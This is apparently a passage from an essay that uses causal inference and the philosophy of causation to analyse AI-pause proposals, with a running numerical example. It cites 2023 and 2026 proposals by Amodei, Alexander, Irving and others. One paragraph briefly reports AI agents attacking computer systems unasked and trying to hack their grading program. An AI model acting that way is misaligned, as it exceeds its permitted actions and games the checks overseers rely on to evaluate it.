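Epidemiologists have the same problem with body weight. Many observational studies have found that obese people die younger, and researchers often describe the difference as the effect of obesity. Sarah Taubman and Miguel Hernán argue in *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008) that this effect is ill-defined because the studies don't specify how anyone's weight would change. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less, having surgery or taking up smoking. Each method could bring a person to the same weight but with a different risk of death.

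The argument rests on a condition that statisticians call *consistency*. Write A for the treatment a person received, Y for what happened to them, and Y(a) for what would happen to them under treatment a. Consistency then requires that

if A = a, then Y(a) = Y.

If a patient received a treatment, the outcome they would have had under that treatment is the outcome they actually had. Researchers rely on this assumption whenever they use treated patients to learn what the treatment would do for others. It fails when "treatment a" covers several different things. For example, a man who is thin because he runs every day is poor evidence about what would happen to an obese man who took up smoking to lose weight.

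Hernán and Taubman add that the vagueness makes confounding harder to handle. The reasons people exercise differ from the reasons they smoke, so researchers who haven't specified the method can't tell which reasons to adjust for.

Pearl disagrees with part of this in a 2018 reply, where he argues that the effect of obesity is a meaningful feature of a causal model even if nobody can set a person's weight directly. That may be right for scientists who want to know how the body works, but a doctor has to prescribe a diet or an operation, and a legislator has to vote on a particular bill.

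The running example depends on consistency too. To calculate the effect of imposing a pause everywhere, we applied the 3 percent risk from the 400 worlds with a pause and no alarm to another 7,600 worlds in which no government had chosen to pause. This is correct only if the imposed pause is the same kind as the chosen ones.

If do(pause) averages over different kinds of pause, the estimate can depend heavily on how likely each kind is. Suppose the risk is 14 percent if nobody pauses, and only two kinds of pause are possible. An international pause with reliable inspections would cut the risk to 5.6 percent. A pause in one country would raise it to 15.4 percent, because less careful developers elsewhere would take the lead. Two forecasters who agree on all these figures can still give different estimates for do(pause). One who expects four pauses in five to be international will give 7.6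 percent, and one who expects one in five will give 13.4 percent.

### Woodward's conditions for an intervention

Besides the pause itself, a forecaster needs to know how it comes about, since the method of imposing it can also affect the risk. The philosopher James Woodward sets out what an ideal intervention requires in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

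1. I causes X.
2. When I takes certain values, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that works by a route avoiding X.

Here X is the pause, Y is the catastrophe, and I is whatever brings the pause about. None of the conditions requires a human agent, so a natural event could count as an intervention. Woodward differs in this from philosophers who explain causation through human agency.

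A frightening accident that leads Congress to act fails the fourth condition because it is confounded by the danger of the technology, which makes such an accident more likely.

Another reason smoking fails as an intervention on weight is that it also damages the lungs. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it directly changes something besides its target. Suppose the law imposing a pause also doubles the funding for safety research, and the government relaxes its export controls on computer chips to win China's agreement. Both changes could affect the risk independently of the pause. A legislator voting on the whole package needs a forecast that includes them, while one deciding whether to remove the pause from the package needs a forecast that holds the other two changes fixed.

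P(catastrophe | do(pause)) should always include the side effects of the pause itself. If foreign companies speed up because American ones have stopped, the pause caused that acceleration, so the probability should include any effect it has on the risk of catastrophe.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2026

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That September, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate about pausing AI. The participants disagreed about what "pause" meant and whether a pause was possible or desirable. They agreed more about what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban training runs that used more than a certain amount of computing power, monitor advanced chips to enforce the ban at home, and refuse to export chips to countries that hadn't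 joined.

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, made two objections, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first was that the world would probably never establish a global pause that achieved what its supporters wanted. The second was that a successful pause would still do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. In the example with two kinds of pause, the first objection concerns how often a pause would be international, and the second concerns the 5.6 percent, at least if "catastrophe" includes tyranny.

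Some supporters saw a national pause as a stop-gap that would give countries time to negotiate. Belrose replied under the post that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't ensure that a global agreement will follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if no agreement followed. A forecast for do(national pause) has to include both the chance that it leads to an international pause and the chance that it doesn't.

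By 2026 the proposals had become more varied. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

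Under pacing, as Amodei uses the term, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But his proposed legislation would limit how far AI systems could take over building their successors. If a pause is defined broadly as a halt or limit, such rules count as one, so a forecast conditional on "a pause" could include Amodei's plan even though he opposes pausing.

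In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes two other versions. Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If there is no global pause, Plan C is for the leading companies that take safety seriously to pause together. They would pause for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals allowed, which might be two months or six. They would spend that time on alignment research and release a superintelligent system just before the rivals caught up. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop at once, whatever their rivals do.

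Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacks the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In the form Irving defends, a leading company stops its largest training runs, or all research aimed at making AI more capable. It moves the staff to alignment and existing products instead of dismissing them. If other companies don't follow, it starts training again.

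| Proposal | Who acts | What they do | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI companies | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Amodei | Leading companies, with governments | Slow progress and allow time for checks | As long as safety work needs |
| Alexander's Plan A | All countries | Stop AI development | Preferably decades |
| Alexander's Plan C | The leading safety-minded companies | Stop and study their most advanced models | Until rivals are about to catch up |
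| Irving | One company | Stop training or capability research | Until it is clear that others won't follow |

A forecaster could expect a global halt to halve the risk and a six-month halt at one company to have almost no effect. Neither estimate would be evidence for or against the other.

### Which effects belong to which pause

People on both sides usually agree that safety researchers need time, but they disagree about when that time would be most useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 far more informative, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

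If he is right, the running example is too simple, because it assumes that a pause removes 40 percent of the risk with or without an alarm. One of the two events that changed Amodei's mind was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Alarming models like these are also the ones researchers can learn from. An alarm may then be a sign both that the risk is high and that a pause would remove a larger share of it.

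Alexander's Plan C takes this reasoning further, since the companies would do their safety research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. He admits that the plan is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to accelerating, because the careful companies must first build dangerous AI faster than everyone else. A forecast for Plan C has to include the risk from this race as well as from the few months of pausing at the end. A forecast for the pause alone would make the plan look better than it is.

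In 2023, participants raised another problem with waiting. Governments take years to negotiate a treaty, so a country that waits for the most useful moment to begin talks may get its agreement too late.

Catch-up growth is mainly a concern with temporary pauses that stop training and little else. While companies can't train larger models, chip makers can keep improving their chips and researchers can keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, companies can use several years of improvements at once, and a longer pause gives them more improvements to use. AI might then advance so quickly that society has less time to adapt than it would have had without a pause.

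Governments could prevent catch-up growth by also restricting chip production and research into new methods. They would then have to monitor laboratories and perhaps individual researchers, in addition to a few large data centres, which raises Belrose's worry about tyranny again. So the risks from catch-up growth and intrusive enforcement don't simply add up across all pauses, because a version that reduces one will often increase the other.

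Objections about foreign development apply most strongly to a unilateral pause. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both slow the training of new models while continuing to run existing ones. The opponent keeps replying that China will train faster while America pauses. The supporter is describing a mutual pause and the opponent is predicting the effect of a unilateral one, so their argument can't establish whether they disagree.

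The supporter concedes that China might refuse to join, or might join and cheat in secret. These worries do apply to a mutual pause, and how much they matter depends on inspections, so a forecaster should treat "mutual pause with inspections" and "mutual pause on trust" as separate policies. Defining the condition as "a mutual pause that everyone obeys" would leave out the agreements that fail, as would counting only pauses that last two years.

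It is harder to decide whether do(pause) should cover the possibility of a ban that never ends. Biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed them under new rules. But Germany announced a three-month moratorium on part of its nuclear industry in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and went on to close all its nuclear power stations. Governments might also struggle to end an AI pause if companies had to prove that their systems were safe, since nobody knows how to prove that.

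Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little danger that a pause would never end. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to become permanent even without a law requiring it. wolajacy argues that AI progress depends in the short run on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. On this view, a loss of investor confidence leads to an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress.

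The investment argument is stronger against a worldwide halt than against Irving's proposal, under which the company's staff continue to improve products it can sell. It's also mostly about the downsides of a pause. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone could accept this and still believe that a permanent ban would bring P(catastrophe | do(pause)) close to zero, unless they count the loss of AI's benefits as a catastrophe.

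### Should do(pause) hold politics fixed?

A pause without public alarm may be weakly enforced. Companies would look for exemptions, inspectors would have small budgets, and the next government might repeal the law. After an alarm, the same law might have enough support to work. In a causal graph,

alarm → public support → strict enforcement → catastrophe,

where strict enforcement lowers the risk and matters only if there is a pause to enforce.

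We can add this to the running example. Suppose a pause still cuts the risk from 50 to 30 percent after an alarm, but a pause that somebody imposes without one removes only a tenth of the risk, which falls from 5 to 4.5 percent. Imposing a pause in every world then gives

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.045 × 0.8 = 0.096,

or 9.6 percent. If inspectors enforced the pause strictly in every world, the risk would be 8.4 percent, as before.

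Under Woodward's conditions, the right figure depends on what X includes. If X is a law, public support is a separate cause of the outcome, so the intervention must not change it, and we get 9.6 percent. If X is a law together with strict enforcement, the intervention sets both, and we get 8.4 percent. A legislator who can pass the law but can't increase public support for it should use the 9.6 percent figure. The 8.4 percent figure is useful to someone who wants to know what better enforcement would add.

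A forecaster who imagines strict enforcement shouldn't explain it by assuming a frightened public and then conclude that the technology must be dangerous. That brings the alarm back into a question meant to exclude its influence, and moves the answer towards the evidential figure of 22.3 percent.

Campaigners may be able to increase public support without any new evidence of danger. If their campaign led to strict enforcement everywhere and did nothing else, the risk would again be 8.4 percent. But campaigns can have other effects. One 2023 argument against campaigning for a pause was that public pressure would lead AI companies to do safety work that looks good instead of work that reduces the risk. A campaign with this effect is a fat-handed intervention, and its total effect could be worse than that of the pause it wins.

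An alarm doesn't guarantee strict enforcement either. On 29 September 2026, a few weeks after several AI executives had begun calling for a slowdown, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei views the accord more favorably and says it recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside companies. Even as he describes it, the accord isn't the strict pause that the running example assumes after an alarm.

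The accord also shows why it matters who imposes the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. This gives a forecaster a reason to expect less from a limit that companies design and enforce themselves than from the same limit enforced by an independent regulator, though it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

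Public alarm could also make a pause less effective. Legislators who write a law within weeks of an accident may restrict the systems that were in the news and miss more dangerous ones. A forecaster who expects this should assign a smaller effect to a pause that follows an alarm, even if the police and the courts enforce it well.

### Pausing only after an alarm

Besides pausing now or never pausing, governments can adopt a *trigger policy*, a rule that imposes a pause only if a stated condition is met, such as an alarm going off. Several people argued for this in 2023. One proposed condition was that an AI system had completed most of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. Development would resume once the company developing the system had good evidence that it wouldn't cause the harm in question.

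In the structural causal model, a trigger policy replaces the equation for the pause with "a pause occurs if there is an alarm, and otherwise doesn't". The arrow from alarm to pause remains, but the rule now determines what happens after an alarm, instead of whatever governments would normally do. The risk is

P(catastrophe | do(pause only if alarm)) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.10.

The table gives the results for 10,000 worlds, using the original numbers of the running example.

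| Policy | Worlds with a pause | Catastrophes after an alarm | Catastrophes without an alarm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 14% |
| Pause only after an alarm | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Always pause | 10,000 | 600 | 240 | 8.4% |

A pause lowers the risk by 20 percentage points if there is an alarm and by 2 points if there isn't. The trigger policy therefore achieves 4 of the 5.6 points that a universal pause would achieve, with a fifth as many pauses.

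The evidential figures would still make the rule look harmful, because 30 percent of the worlds with a pause end in catastrophe, compared with 5 percent of those without one.

The 10 percent risk under the trigger policy is also easier to estimate than the 8.4 percent risk of always pausing. It requires the risk with a pause after an alarm and the risk without a pause when there is no alarm. Governments commonly act this way already, so the forecaster has less need to imagine unusual situations. If governments never paused without an alarm, the risk of always pausing could be anything from 6 to 86 percent (see the discussion of overlap), but the risk under the trigger policy would still be exactly 10 percent. Weak enforcement without public support doesn't change the 10 percent either, because the trigger policy never imposes a pause without an alarm.

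On these numbers alone, always pausing is the best policy. But a pause delays medical treatments and other benefits of AI, and we can represent this by a cost *c*, measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk. Someone with a *c* of 5 would accept a risk 5 points higher to avoid a pause. If the cost is the same with and without an alarm, the totals are

- 14 for never pausing,
- 10 + 0.2*c* for pausing only after an alarm,
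- 8.4 + *c* for always pausing.

A pause is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds its cost, *c*. The benefit is 2 without an alarm and 20 with one, so the trigger policy beats always pausing when *c* is above 2 and beats never pausing when *c* is below 20.

| Cost of a pause (*c*) | Never pause | Only after an alarm | Always pause | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10.2 | 9.4 | Always pause |
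| 5 | 14 | 11 | 13.4 | Only after an alarm |
| 25 | 14 | 15 | 33.4 | Never pause |

Grace, who thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, would choose a low *c*, while wolajacy, who expects a pause to end AI progress for a long time, would choose a very high one. They could agree on every probability in the running example and still support opposite policies.

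The trigger policy looks this good partly because the example assumes that an alarm always arrives in time. Suppose governments respond so slowly that a pause after an alarm reduces the risk from 50 percent to only 40, while a pause already in place would reduce it to 30. The risk under the trigger policy is then 12 percent, and the policy is best only if *c* is between 4.5 and 10. Someone may therefore support pausing immediately because they expect the warning to come late, even if they don't think the danger is already obvious.

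Announcing the rule could also change how often governments see an alarm. A company that knows a bad test result will stop its work has a reason to test less or hide the result. If companies hid half the alarms, the dangerous worlds would be just as common, but only half would get a pause, and the risk would again be 12 percent. This is one argument for Amodei's evaluators, who could watch for alarms from inside the companies.

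Somebody also has to decide whether the condition holds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test there for deciding this. Irving doubts that conditional promises are easier to get from companies than an immediate pause, because a company that makes such a promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do. His own proposal has the same difficulty after the pause begins, since the company has to judge when its rivals have failed to follow. A forecast for a trigger policy should therefore specify the test and who applies it, and allow for the chance that they recognize that the condition holds and continue anyway.

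## Does an agent's standpoint turn evidence into causation?

When a legislator votes for a pause, other people may suspect that she has seen an alarming test result and conclude that AI is more dangerous than they thought. She can't easily draw that conclusion from her own vote while she is still making up her mind. *Agency theories* of causation start from this difference and explain a cause as something a free agent could use to bring about something else. If they are right, the interventional reading is the evidential reading from the standpoint of the person choosing.

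The philosophers Price and Liu ask whether causation or rational choice comes first. Suppose that A causes B and that it is rational to do A in order to get B. On the view they call objectivist, doing A is rational because A causes B. On the view they call subjectivist, A counts as a cause of B because doing A is a rational way to get B. Pearl's method fits the objectivist view, because an analyst needs a causal graph before working out what do(pause) would achieve. Agency theorists hold the subjectivist view, on which a forecaster might reach the interventional figure without a graph by taking the standpoint of someone deciding whether to pause.

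### Ramsey on choosing and predicting

Huw Price, in *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, traces the problem to a 1912 lecture by Bertrand Russell, who argued that advanced physics has no use for causes. Its laws relate events at different times without making one the cause of another. Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979, using the example of a letter from an insurance company. The company's customers lived longer than average, but buying a policy would not have been an effective way to live longer. Cartwright argued that we need causal laws, even if physics doesn't mention them, to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

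Price thinks Ramsey had already found a way to keep Cartwright's distinction without adding causes to physics. In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in September 1929 and published in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), Ramsey asked why we think we can affect the future but not the past. Wet pavements this morning make it more likely that it rained last night, so present events can bear on the probability of past ones. Ramsey concluded that only our own present choices are irrelevant to the past, and only for us as we make them. To another person, or to ourselves later, a choice "can serve as a sign of the past".

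Ramsey also said that someone deciding whether to do p needs a degree of belief in the result q given p. They can have this without any definite degree of belief in p, because they can make p true or false and are not trying to find out whether it is true.

Price explains why a choice should be special in this way. It is odd to say that you know how you will vote but are still making up your mind, since someone who knows has nothing left to decide. He reads Ramsey as extending this point from knowledge to evidence, so that people deliberating can't treat any of their beliefs as evidence about what they will choose. Later writers put this as "deliberation screens prediction".

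### Agent probability

Price developed the idea in "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991) and, with Peter Menzies, in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). Menzies and Price propose that A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. A means is effective if the *agent probability* of B is higher given A than given not-A.

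An agent probability is a conditional probability that the agent assesses on the supposition that A comes about "ab initio [from the beginning], as a free act of the agent concerned". The agent supposes that the act begins with the choice, so it has no earlier history that could provide evidence about the world. The correlation between barometer readings and storms disappears on this supposition, so Menzies and Price would call it spurious.

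In the running example, we can follow the reasoning of a legislator whose vote decides whether there is a pause:

1. To an onlooker, an alarm makes a pause more likely.
2. While she deliberates, the legislator treats nothing as evidence about her own choice. For her, an alarm doesn't make a pause any more likely.
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If an alarm is no evidence of a pause, a pause is no evidence of an alarm, so the chance of an alarm given a pause stays at 20 percent.
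4. Her beliefs about the risk with and without an alarm don't change.

Weighting those risks by the 20 percent chance of an alarm, she gets an agent probability of catastrophe of 8.4 percent with a pause and 14 percent without one. A pause is therefore an effective means of avoiding catastrophe, and so by the definition it causes catastrophe not to occur. If the legislator has no probability for her own vote, as Ramsey allowed, she can't use the usual formula for conditional probability, because it divides by that probability. Step 3 then becomes a separate assumption that supposing she chooses a pause does not change her estimate of the danger.

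### What takes the place of the deleted arrow

These are the same figures we got by deleting the arrow from alarm to pause. Pearl's analyst ignores how likely a pause is after an alarm because an intervention overrides it, while the legislator does so because she can't both choose her vote and predict it.

Without a graph, she needs another way to decide which of her beliefs should depend on her choice, and Ramsey proposed using time. If her choice is independent of everything that has already happened, then a common cause in the past can't explain any remaining connection between the choice and a later catastrophe.

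This rule gives sensible results for the two forecasters who agreed on every probability but disagreed about whether alarms cause pauses or pauses cause alarms. If the alarm comes before the vote, the legislator holds its probability at 20 percent and gets a risk of 8.4 percent. If the alarm is instead an accident in a secret project that a pause has driven underground, it comes after the vote, so she can't treat it as settled, and the risk given a pause is 22.3 percent. She needs to know when the alarm occurs, whereas Pearl's analyst needs to know its cause.

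But her standpoint doesn't give her the other numbers. If she knew only the probability of a pause and the evidential risks with and without one, she would find it as hard as anyone else to work out a pause's effect.

### Is the definition circular?

Defining causing as bringing about seems circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. Menzies and Price answered with a comparison to colour. Children learn what it is for something to look red by seeing red things, without first needing a definition of red. Similarly, everyone has experienced, from an early age, doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and can learn what "bringing about" means from those cases.

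Woodward objected that Menzies and Price's appeal to experience makes learning too passive, because people acquire causal concepts largely through practical skills. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense employers use. A school that advertises for someone with teaching experience wants a person who has taught, not one who has only watched others teach.

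Price now prefers to give up defining causation. He wants to explain why creatures like us came to talk about causes, and that explanation requires only that our ancestors acted, not that they had a concept of action. He concedes that the theory would be circular if its purpose were to state what causation consists of, since agency is itself one kind of causation. Ramsey had explained causal laws as habits of judgement, and critics could object that habits themselves work causally. He replied instead that every belief involves causation in this way, because believing something partly consists in acting on it.

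Price's revision answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the theory less useful to a forecaster, who wants to know which causal claims about pauses are true, not how humans came to make them. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that the theory falls short even as an account of how people talk, because the link between agency and our concept of causation can't fully describe the rules by which we use that concept.

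### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, although nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price say that we extend the idea of a cause by analogy. Seismologists can produce small shocks with simulations of moving plates. Because the real situation resembles the simulated one in its intrinsic, non-causal features, we infer that the real plates cause earthquakes.

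Woodward points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that models often fail to scale up. A process that makes no difference in a laboratory tank can dominate over hundreds of kilometres. To know that a model resembles the real thing in the relevant way, we have to know that the same causal processes operate in both, so the resemblance is already causal. Asking what would happen if humans could move the tectonic plates doesn't help much either. The very early universe, for example, was too hot for atoms, let alone people, and it is hard to say what we should imagine somebody doing to intervene there.

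Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Both believe there are causes inside the sun, and neither can experiment there. If ordinary scientific reasoning lets Woodward extend causal claims from the laboratory to the sun, agency theorists can use it too. This seems right as a reply to Woodward, but it leaves open how to tell a good extension from a bad one.

A company can stop training for a month and observe the results, but these are weak evidence for forecasting the effects of a worldwide pause lasting years. To use that evidence, a legislator needs some understanding of how companies and governments would respond to a worldwide pause.

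### Would there be causes without us?

An asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs long before people existed, which might seem impossible if causation depends on agency. Menzies and Price answer that sunsets were red before any animal could see them. We apply our own standards of colour when we describe the distant past, and we can likewise apply our own concept of causation to events that didn't depend on us.

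In 1993, Menzies and Price thought that any creature capable of acting would identify the same causes as we do. Only beings that couldn't act, such as the intelligent trees Michael Dummett imagined, would differ. Price later changed his mind. His later view, *causal perspectivalism*, compares causation to being a foreigner. Foreigners are real, and we can be wrong about them, but people across the border apply the same word to us. Price imagines agents in a distant part of the universe for whom time seems to run the other way. They would call our effects causes, and he thinks neither side would be mistaken.

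If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we may blame the doctor, but we don't blame a stranger in another city who could have brought some. Woodward accepts that this judgment depends on which possibilities we take seriously. For Price, it depends on what a deliberator counts as an option and what she holds fixed. A legislator may treat Chinese policy as fixed and conclude that a national pause would fail because China would take the lead. A diplomat who can negotiate with China may say that the pause would fail because nobody sought an agreement. The two could agree on the probability of every outcome under every combination of policies and still name different causes.

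Price also revises Ramsey's claim that our choices are irrelevant to everything in the past. Dummett had pointed out that a person could consistently try to influence a past event, provided they had no way of finding out about it before acting. Price concludes that we hold fixed whatever we could know in advance, which usually coincides with the past. A secret test result is a past event that somebody could look up before the vote, so the legislator should hold it fixed even if she hasn't seen it.

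Van Aken (2018), in *Causal Interactionism*, argues that Price and Woodward are closer than they think. In his view, both treat causal claims as objective only relative to a framework that people have chosen. But they seem to disagree about causes that nobody ever uses. Woodward thinks a causal relationship would hold even if we could not exploit it. Ramsey imagined people who had always believed, for no reason, that strawberries would make them ill, and so never ate any. He denied that there is a further fact about what would have happened if they had. When we say they would have been fine, we are applying our own rule, and their mistake was that they never experimented. A government that never pauses because it is sure pauses backfire would be in the same position.

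### Free acts can still be confounded

The objection that matters most for forecasts is that a free choice can still be confounded. In one of Woodward's examples, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and then freely chooses to set the barometer to match. Storms still follow low settings, but the settings don't cause them.

Whether this defeats the agency theory depends on whose probabilities we use. The experimenter already knows the pressure, so choosing a setting gives her no new reason to expect a storm, and her agent probabilities are correct. A colleague who has only a list of her settings and the weather that followed would find a correlation and might mistake it for causation.

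An influence that the agent doesn't notice is harder to deal with. Woodward mentions a badly designed trial in which a researcher unconsciously lets patients' health affect who gets the drug. Each decision feels free to the researcher, but the results are still biased.

Treating a choice as independent of the past also does not rule out side effects that come after it. Woodward's example is a useless drug that appears to work because patients feel better when somebody treats them. Recovery is more likely if the experimenter freely gives the drug, so by Menzies and Price's definition taking the drug causes recovery. Suppose, similarly, that a halt in training would do nothing by itself, but a vote for one would scare investors away from the most dangerous projects. The legislator should count that benefit when deciding how to vote. But she would be wrong to tell a company that it could get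 the same benefit by quietly halting its own training.

An agency theorist could add that the free act must be unrelated to other causes of the outcome and must affect the outcome only through A. According to the encyclopedia, parts of Price's 1991 paper suggest the first requirement. With both added, a free act comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, but the definition of causation now uses the word "cause". In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) argues that the original definition counts too many things as causes, and that repairing it makes it viciously circular. He considers this dilemma a more serious fault than the theory's circularity or its focus on human beings. He argues that Woodward's theory is circular in the same way, so it can't define causation either, though he thinks part of it can explain why experiments are such a good way to learn about causes.

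Price accepts Woodward's point and again compares causation to colour. He borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's story about John, who works in a tie shop and learns that ties can look a different colour under electric light. John still trusts his eyes, but he learns when to correct them. Price thinks we also start by presuming that our free acts are unconfounded and then learn the exceptions. Woodward has suggested something similar about human psychology. A person who flips a switch in an unfamiliar house and sees a light come on will usually be right to conclude that the switch controls the light, even without checking for confounders.

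This reply keeps the presumption as a rule of thumb but gives up the original definition, because anyone who corrects for the exceptions needs to know what influenced their choice and what else the choice affects.

### One pause, two observers

Suppose the legislator has the deciding vote on a pause, and an outside forecaster shares her beliefs about alarms and risks. Developers have run a secret test, and neither the legislator nor the forecaster knows whether the result was alarming. Both put the chance of an alarm at 20 percent, after allowing for what a tied vote might suggest about the result. Some of her colleagues have seen the result, and the forecaster expects their mood to affect her. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will vote for a pause if there was an alarm, and a 5 percent chance if there wasn't.

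He will put the risk of catastrophe at 22.3 percent if he learns only that she voted for the pause, and at 10.2 percent if he learns only that she voted against it. While deliberating, she puts the risk at 8.4 percent if she votes for the pause and 14 percent if she votes against it.

Both of them have calculated correctly, but her 8.4 percent is a poor prediction. If the forecaster is right about her colleagues' influence, then over many such votes catastrophe would follow her votes for a pause more than twice as often as she had estimated. After the vote, she could treat her vote as evidence about the past, as Ramsey allowed, and raise her estimate to 22.3 percent, having learned nothing except how she voted. Her two figures are useful for comparing the options, because both assume the same chance of an alarm, but not for judging how worried to be once she has chosen.

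She can improve on them by examining herself before she votes. If she notices that she is leaning towards a pause, that leaning already exists, so she can treat it as evidence rather than a choice. If it is as good a sign of an alarm as the vote would be, her probability of an alarm rises to 71.4 percent, and she should use this figure for both options.

| What the legislator knows | Chance of an alarm | Risk if she votes for a pause | Risk if she votes against |
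|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the test | 20% | 8.4% | 14% |
| She is leaning towards a pause | 71.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |
| The result was alarming | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| The result was not alarming | 0% | 3% | 5% |

Once she has noticed her leaning, she agrees with the forecaster that the risk given a pause is 22.3 percent, but they still disagree about the risk given a vote against. He puts it at 10.2 percent because a vote against would suggest to him that there had been no alarm. She can't reassure herself this way, because whatever made her lean towards a pause would still be there if she voted against it. In every row of the table, voting for the pause removes 40 percent of the risk.

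An interventionist such as Woodward would say that her vote isn't an intervention as long as the alarm can influence it. The forecaster can still ask what an intervention would do, and with the same information he will get 8.4 and 14 percent, as she does. On this account her standpoint gives her no special access to the effect of a pause. She may hold the chance of an alarm fixed because the alarm can influence her vote but not the other way around.

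An agency theorist would reverse this explanation. On this view, we say that the influence runs from the alarm to the vote because nobody could use a vote today to change the result of yesterday's test. The forecaster can also work out the 8.4 percent, by imagining that he faces her choice. Both figures are then correct, 8.4 percent for the person choosing and 22.3 percent for an observer.

The two accounts give the same numbers here, so a forecaster can estimate the effect of a pause without choosing between them. The interventionist has the simpler explanation of why the legislator should examine her leaning, which is that she believes her colleagues' mood has affected her. That is a causal belief about herself, and she can't get it just by regarding her choice as free. An agency theorist could answer that we understand this kind of influence through our own experience of persuading people.

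Either way, she can treat only her own vote as a free choice. If the bill passes by 80 votes, no single member decided the outcome, and the size of the majority gives her as much evidence about the test as it gives the forecaster. She also partly has to predict her own later votes. To estimate whether Congress will still be paying for inspections in two years, she has to forecast how she will vote by then. Ramsey noted in passing that people can ask whether they will manage to keep something up, but only by thinking of their future self as if it were somebody else.

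## Which probability should guide a decision to pause?

A legislator who hasn't seen the test result could have four estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The risk is 22.3 percent given a pause and 10.2 percent given none, but 8.4 percent if somebody imposes a pause and 14 percent if somebody prevents one. She will vote against a pause if she compares the first two figures, and for one if she compares the last two, unless its drawbacks outweigh the reduction in risk.

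Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which comparison is rational. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news, and causal decision theorists choose the act that would cause the best results. In a review of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) asks whether rational choice aims "for good effects or for good news".

### Evidential and causal expected value

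Both kinds of theorist rank acts by expected value, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Write A for an act, S for a state of the world such as catastrophe or no catastrophe, and u(A, S) for how good the result would be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book set out the evidential theory, used ordinary conditional probabilities:

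V(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(A, S).

In the running example, we can count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and a pause as a loss of *c*, measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk. The expected loss is then 22.3 + *c* with a pause and 10.2 without one. On these figures, the legislator should refuse a pause even if *c* is zero.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed an alternative in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He replaced P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case". Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, developed the idea. With A > S standing for the conditional, their formula is

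U(A) = Σ P(A > S) u(A, S).

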